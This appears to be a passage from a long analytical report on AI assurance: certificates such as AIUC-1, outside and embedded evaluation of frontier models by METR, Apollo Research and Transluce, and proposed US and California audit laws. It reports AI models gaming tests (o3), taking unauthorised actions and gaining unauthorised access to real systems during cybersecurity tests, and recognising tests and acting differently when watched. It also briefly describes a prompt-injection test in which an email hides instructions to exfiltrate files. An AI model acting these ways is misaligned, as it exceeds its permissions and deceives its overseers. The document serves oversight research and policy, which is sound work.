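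The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their review was in effect a back-check on the regulator, and it suggests that the department was missing most of the problems an outsider could spot. The cases are only potential violations, for the same reason that Wright and colleagues could not count the missing audits as violations.

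A software customer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor provides a SOC 2 report. Job applicants have no comparable power over an employer, so enforcement of the bias audit requirement depended on a regulator that rarely checked. Employers willing to decide that the law did not cover their tools could avoid the audit more easily than a vendor could avoid a customer's demand.

### Certificates for AI products

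AI vendors can now buy certificates that deal with AI more directly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to manage AI risks. Zeltser notes that it does not target the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Certifiers can seek accreditation themselves. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the accreditation body ANAB first approved a certifier for the standard in September 2024.

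A good management system should make accidents less likely, but a well-managed company can still sell a dangerous product. A company might record that its agent could leak customer data, put a manager in charge of the risk and review it every quarter, and the agent could still leak the data. The PIP implant audits had the same limitation.

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025, adds tests of the agent itself. The start-up that launched it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also sells insurance for AI agents. The standard has more than 50 controls, with a yearly audit and technical tests at least every quarter. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and holds the certificate, says the process involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in an email to see whether the agent obeys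 it and sends out private files.

These tests can expose faults that a review of policies would miss, but they cannot show that an agent is safe against every attack. An agent that fails one in every 1,000 attacks of a certain kind still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. A real attacker can also try something the testers never thought of. If the vendor changes the agent every month, a quarterly test will examine only one version in three.

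In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer the two kinds of assurance together, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Some vendors also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Fieldguide has all three. Each covers a different part of the risk:

| Certificate | What it attests | What it does not attest |
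|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The listed controls worked over a stated period | That the AI behaves safely, or that systems outside the scope are secure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI meets the standard | That any particular AI product is safe |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent met the standard's controls and passed its tests | That the agent can resist untested attacks, or that later versions are equally safe |

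The pairing helps a customer who would otherwise have seen only a SOC 2 report. If both reports are honest, the customer learns something about the company's data security and about how the agent responded to attacks.

AIUC has mixed incentives. It writes the standard, runs the quarterly tests, and earns money when more companies seek certification. But its insurance business may give it a reason to be strict, because it could have to pay if a certified agent causes harm. Members of the consortium advising AIUC on the standard have different interests too. They include more than 250 security leaders from large companies, who may want to know which agents are safe to buy. The accounting firm KPMG is also joining, after getting a certificate for its own AI. AIUC's co-founder said the certification was "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" between the two firms.

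Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Schellman was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, so its chief executive has an interest in persuading customers to value careful audits. But the warning fits AIUC-1 well because, according to Schellman, the standard assesses specific agent deployments. A vendor can therefore certify its customer-service agent while selling a second, untested agent built on the same AI model.

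## Outside evaluation of frontier AI models

AIUC-1 tests agents, which vendors often build on another company's model. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, also let outsiders, usually called evaluators, test the models themselves. Evaluators check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also look for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, perhaps while hiding this from its testers.

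None of these evaluations is a release certificate in the way a CE mark is. The evaluators work under voluntary agreements, and no developer is known to have given one of them the power to stop a release. A developer that gets a bad result can publish it and release the model anyway. Evaluators therefore cannot sell permission to release, which removes one of the incentives that damaged credit ratings. But they depend on developers for access to the models, which creates other incentives.

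### How testing before release began

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in March 2023. One of the groups that tested GPT-4 later became METR. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, started a few months after GPT-4's release. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, it built a demonstration in which a language model strategically deceived its users when put under pressure (Apollo Research, 2024). The British and American governments set up their own AI safety institutes at about the same time.

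OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, went through a typical round of tests. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development, and the versions it was considering for launch. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in the system card, the document about a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. OpenAI therefore decided which outside results to include.

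METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, but it thought that more work would have produced higher scores. Short tests can understate a model's abilities because evaluators can only measure what they manage to get the model to do. If one of 20 ways of setting up a task brings out a dangerous ability, a team with time to try five will miss it three times in four. METR also said that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

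METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free model access and free tokens, the units developers use to bill customers. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. The first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR says Anthropic shared drafts and unpublished evidence for it. A later review examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

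METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found that Anthropic had not shown it to be true. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the survey. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but further evidence had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them.

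Government institutes can also publish findings. On 4 August 2026, the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic responded with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists changes and includes plans for a METR review.

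### What a test before release can miss

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers use new models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. The risk also depends on things a test of the model doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors everything the model does.

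The model may also notice that it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

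PIP knew when TÜV Rheinland's auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. A model that recognises when it is being tested could similarly mislead evaluators, even if its developer is honest. One remedy is to sample what the model does when it has no reason to suspect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that looking at random interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

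Some evaluators think even the word "audit" overstates what they can do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators of frontier models have no comparable measurement or limit for this risk.

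Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, place current best practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so this criticism comes partly from evaluators.

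### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

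A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

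*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but Amodei said that it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. METR can tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether the findings depended on it.

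### OpenAI's four assessors

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
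| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to confirm what its staff say if Apollo cannot |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
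| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. It can teach a model to pursue the reward in ways nobody intended, so METR wants to examine the records of a large training run.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo can publish what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo might look for proof in the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats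 the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from past tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. OpenAI must approve each team member. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.

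The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a model is still internal. OpenAI effectively has the veto over publishing this work that Anthropic gave up. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company should see the unpublished results.

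Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's than an assessor's. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it, though Goodfire's refusal also suggests that it values its independence.

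### METR's October review of the risk of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support the view that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, so a misaligned model would have difficulty causing harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards have a reasonable chance of preventing the worst outcomes. The case could therefore hold even if one of these claims were wrong.

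On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

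METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as the verdict, because models keep getting more capable. Suppose Anthropic's models would need two more years to become capable of serious covert harm if they kept improving at the pace of 2025. If they are now improving twice as fast, they will need only one. A reader who saw only "risk is low" might expect the conclusion to hold for much longer than METR's reasoning supports.

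The doubt about METR's methods also limits how much a reader can learn from its agreement with Anthropic. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and METR would agree 95% of the time if that were true. If METR would also agree 60% of the time when the risk was high, its agreement should raise the reader's confidence only to 86%. If METR would wrongly agree just 10% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise to 97%. An evaluator should therefore tell readers how likely it is to miss a problem.

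Anthropic had already admitted some weaknesses in its report, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR's main addition came from reading the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of knowing it.

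The review predated the new access arrangements. METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor edits but changed none of their conclusions.

### METR's November assessment of research acceleration

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If they speed it up enough, models could become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them. METR therefore tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

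METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

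METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this guess very uncertain.

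Some of this was new to the public because it came from unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models made that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative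 than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic could have reached the same decision without it.

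According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such information from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more.

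METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore examine the estimate based on test scores and disagree with it. They must trust METR on much else, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even seeing all of it might not have settled the matter.

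### Access that the developer can withdraw

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges calls the comparison misleading because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

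Anthropic pays METR no fee, but the risk of losing access can influence an evaluator somewhat as the risk of losing a fee would. An evaluator that loses access can no longer do the work that attracts its staff and donors, and it may worry that other developers will hear that it is difficult to work with. A company can create this pressure without threatening anyone, simply by being slow to renew an agreement.

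METR's behaviour so far is some evidence against this worry. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, and kept its access. But each time it also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic has not yet had to decide how to treat an evaluator that publicly calls a model dangerous just before its planned release, so these reviews are weak evidence of how either side would behave under that pressure.

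Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight when making decisions.

### Shared staff, friends and beliefs

Many people in AI safety have worked together or know each other socially. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants.

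*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives two more examples. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials point out that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to evaluate its models.

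It is hard to find people who understand how frontier AI models are trained and have never worked with anyone who trains them, but this shortage doesn't make the connected experts impartial. A waiting period between jobs would help a little, and OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. These rules could address a recent job or a shareholding more easily than a friendship.

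Relying on donations instead of fees doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). An evaluator could feel pressure from its largest donors if they had also invested in a developer or held strong views about AI policy. An evaluator should therefore disclose its donors and their stakes in the companies it examines.

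Critics have also faulted some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. The concern could be that evaluators who share this worry exaggerate the danger, or that they are too lenient with Anthropic because it says it shares the worry.

METR's reviews don't fit either version very well. METR agreed three times that the risk was low, which an evaluator determined to find danger would hardly have done, but it also said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so it was not simply protecting the company. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion on that question differed from what it already believed. Still, shared beliefs can affect which risks people think to examine, and the published reviews can't show what everyone involved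 overlooked.

Working inside the company could add to these problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks become part of the company and find it harder to criticise. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. Boeing's authorised representatives had inside knowledge but divided loyalties, and Boeing paid their salaries, whereas METR's staff are at least not employed by the company they evaluate.

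### What access and repeated work have found

The best reply to these criticisms is that evaluators with deep access keep finding things that others missed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

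Anthropic, not METR, found the incident, because it had to prepare its records for someone else to read. This is an ordinary benefit of any audit. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The incidents also show that outside testing carries risks. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An evaluator that tests a model's ability to hack needs to secure its systems as carefully as the developer does.

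Working repeatedly with the same company has also helped evaluators in other ways. METR could compare Anthropic's private and public wording in the autumn partly because it had reviewed earlier reports and knew what to ask for. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI follows several joint studies, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming (covertly working against their developers). An evaluator that started from scratch with each model would probably spend much of its limited time learning how the company works.

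Long relationships between evaluators and developers still need an outside check. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The OpenAI pilots may provide a modest outside check, because METR and Apollo Research will both look for misaligned behaviour related to training. Their questions and data differ, so this is not a true back-check. But if one found clear attempts at subversion in records that the other had also examined and judged harmless, readers would learn something about the evaluators as well as about OpenAI.

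## Laws and agreements that call for AI auditors

METR and Apollo Research can examine a frontier AI developer only as long as the developer allows it. A law could require developers to give auditors access, and in 2026 American lawmakers began writing such laws. Illinois now requires yearly outside audits of major developers, California has set rules for the auditors, and a bill in Congress would do both nationally. Neither the federal bill nor the California laws would make a favourable audit a condition of releasing a model, so they would not create release certificates. But a law can make an audit valuable to the audited company in other ways, for example by protecting a certified company from lawsuits.

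### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for licensed private auditors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their reasons were that government agencies are slow and struggle to hire people who understand the newest AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to anyone outside.

In a regulatory market, the government sets a target, such as a maximum number of robotaxi crashes per million miles. It licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of meeting the target, and each AI company must hire one. The government mostly supervises the private regulators, and it can take away the licence of one whose clients keep missing the target.

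This could work well for robotaxis. The companies would still choose and pay their regulators, as device makers do with notified bodies, but a lenient regulator's clients would soon have too many crashes.

Regulators are much harder to judge by the catastrophes their clients cause, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient one's have a 2% chance. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, but the lenient one has an 82% chance. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare it from needing.

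### Two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a version of this idea into American law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the bill comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee.

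The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might escape its developer's control or help somebody build a biological weapon.

Larger developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The largest would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government has licensed to assess AI developers:

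| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Developer's AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Do its framework and practices control catastrophic risk well enough? |
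| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

The developer may pay for the compliance audit but can't make any payment depend on the result. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. These bans would stop crude arrangements such as a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor could still lose future fees from that client if its report is harsh.

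The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could ban result-dependent pay for IVOs too, or go further and assign them to developers.

Both kinds of auditor would have a legal right to see unredacted records and speak to staff. This would be a large change from the present, when OpenAI can decide whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. An IVO would also have to examine how a developer uses its models internally, before any release.

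### Auditing a company against its own promises

Every developer large enough to need the compliance audit would have to publish a safety framework. It would describe, for example, which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them and how it decides whether to release a model. The auditor would then report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework.

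The difficulty is that the developer writes the framework. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge every month but runs only 11 tests in a year. Its auditor has to consider reporting the missed test. A rival that promises one test a year and runs it gets a clean report, although it has tested far less. The first developer has a good reason to promise less next year, especially since breaking its own framework could bring civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

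The bill limits this problem in two ways. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law's enactment and review them every year. A developer that significantly changes its framework must also publish a justification no later than 30 days after the change. A developer that expects to break a promise can therefore remove it from the framework before explaining why.

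Much therefore depends on how demanding the minimum requirements are. The bill lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the response to serious incidents, but doesn't say how safe a model must be. If the Under Secretary's rules don't specify this either, a framework could cover every required subject but contain only weak commitments.

The audit would still be worth having because it could reveal whether a developer publishes strict promises and then ignores them, which outsiders can hardly detect now.

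### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO's question is harder to evade because it concerns whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $300 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model meets the standard, but at 5% the expected harm is $500 billion and it fails. The threshold is 3%, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% risk of this kind from a 5% one.

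The standard also seems too weak when the benefits are large. Suppose a model has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that risk. The safeguard would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, far more than it costs, but the standard doesn't require it because the model already passes without it. A better rule would also require the developer to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

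It is reasonable to weigh benefits, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might block a model that would save many lives through medical research, and it would be just as hard to tell whether a model met a fixed limit on risk. But the developer usually knows most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to estimate them generously, while many of the people who would bear the harm get little of the benefit.

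The standard's vagueness also makes auditor shopping more attractive. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the applicant's plan adequate. If one licensed method tends to produce lower estimates of risk, developers will prefer the IVO that uses it. The bill doesn't limit how often a developer may change IVOs or require it to disclose which others it approached. European device makers must at least disclose earlier refusals.

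The bill allows but does not require the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This could help a good deal if the Under Secretary regularly sent a second IVO to repeat part of the first one's work. That would come close to a back-check, though the two IVOs might still share a method or a mistaken belief.

### After a bad report

A developer that receives an IVO's report has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate, and the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary. The developer also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If the Attorney General thinks the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary can review the redactions.

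The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action, but it doesn't itself require the developer to make the recommended changes. Depending on those rules, a bad report might have serious consequences or mainly produce more paperwork.

If an IVO decides that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, without warning if there is no time to give one. This first order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

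To release a model, a developer would need a current registration with the Commerce Department and a published report on the model and its risks. It would not need a favourable report from anyone, so the IVO's report serves to warn the government. This avoids some of the problems with release certificates, because a slow or critical IVO can't keep the product off the market and a developer can't buy permission from it.

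But a Secretary of Commerce might hesitate to act on the alarm if that means switching off a model that millions of people and businesses use every day, particularly if the developer's own experts disagree with the IVO. The IVO might also hesitate to raise the alarm. Its 72-hour duty begins only when it has decided that the risk is imminent, so an IVO that wants to keep its client can call a danger serious but not imminent. Notified bodies were in a similar position under *Schmitt*, where the duty to investigate began only once they had evidence of a problem.

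### Immunity for the verifier

The FRONTIER Act does not give developers a liability shield, which would protect them from some claims for damages in return for holding a certificate, but it does protect the IVOs. If a model that a licensed IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or the representatives of those killed or seriously injured, can sue the IVO for the loss. They must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's rules cannot be guilty of such misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in property could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the misconduct was wilful.

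A practical argument for this is that an evaluator with a budget of a few million dollars could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe and might be unable to insure against it. Careful organisations might then stay out of the market, leaving it to those with little to lose.

The immunity also gives an IVO less reason to be careful, because it removes the threat of damages. Clients that need a licensed IVO may keep hiring one with a poor reputation, so the main threat left is that the IVO could lose its licence.

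The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. It might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

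The threat to revoke an IVO's licence is also credible only if developers can hire another IVO. Europe's shortage of notified bodies forced governments to relax their deadlines, and a shortage of IVOs could likewise make an Under Secretary reluctant to revoke a licence. Under the bill, the largest developers must hire an IVO within a year after the government first licenses one that can take on work. Several developers might then be competing for one or two IVOs. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

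### California's SB 813 and the shield it lost

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028. An IVO must have technical expertise and manage its conflicts of interest. The company it assesses can pay it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

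Nobody has to hire an IVO. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law doesn't require an audit as a condition of developing or deploying an AI system. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

Earlier drafts of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies a much stronger reason to volunteer. In the first version that dealt with AI, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the company could have defeated the claim by showing that the model was certified at the time, which is called an affirmative defence. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant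 to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

To see what these changes do to a certificate's value, take a developer facing a $100 million claim that it has a 40% chance of losing. The chances in this table are invented:

| Version of SB 813 | Chance of losing with a certificate or audit | Reduction in expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | 0% | $40 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 15% | $25 million |
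| Audit counts as evidence | 35% | $5 million |

The affirmative defence is worth $40 million even if the audit was careless, because the court would ask only whether the certificate existed. Partnoy described the same kind of regulatory license in credit ratings. Under the enacted law, the injured person's lawyers can attack the audit, so a thorough audit should help the developer more than a superficial one. The certificate is worth less in total under that law, but more of its value depends on the quality of the audit.

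Supporters of a shield can reply that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. Good audits are expensive, and a company that expects an audit to help it little in court may not bother. Having dropped the shield, California may find that few developers hire an IVO unless their customers or insurers demand it. But a shield moves losses from the developer to the people its model has hurt, so it makes sense only if certified models are much safer than others, and nobody can yet show that they would be.

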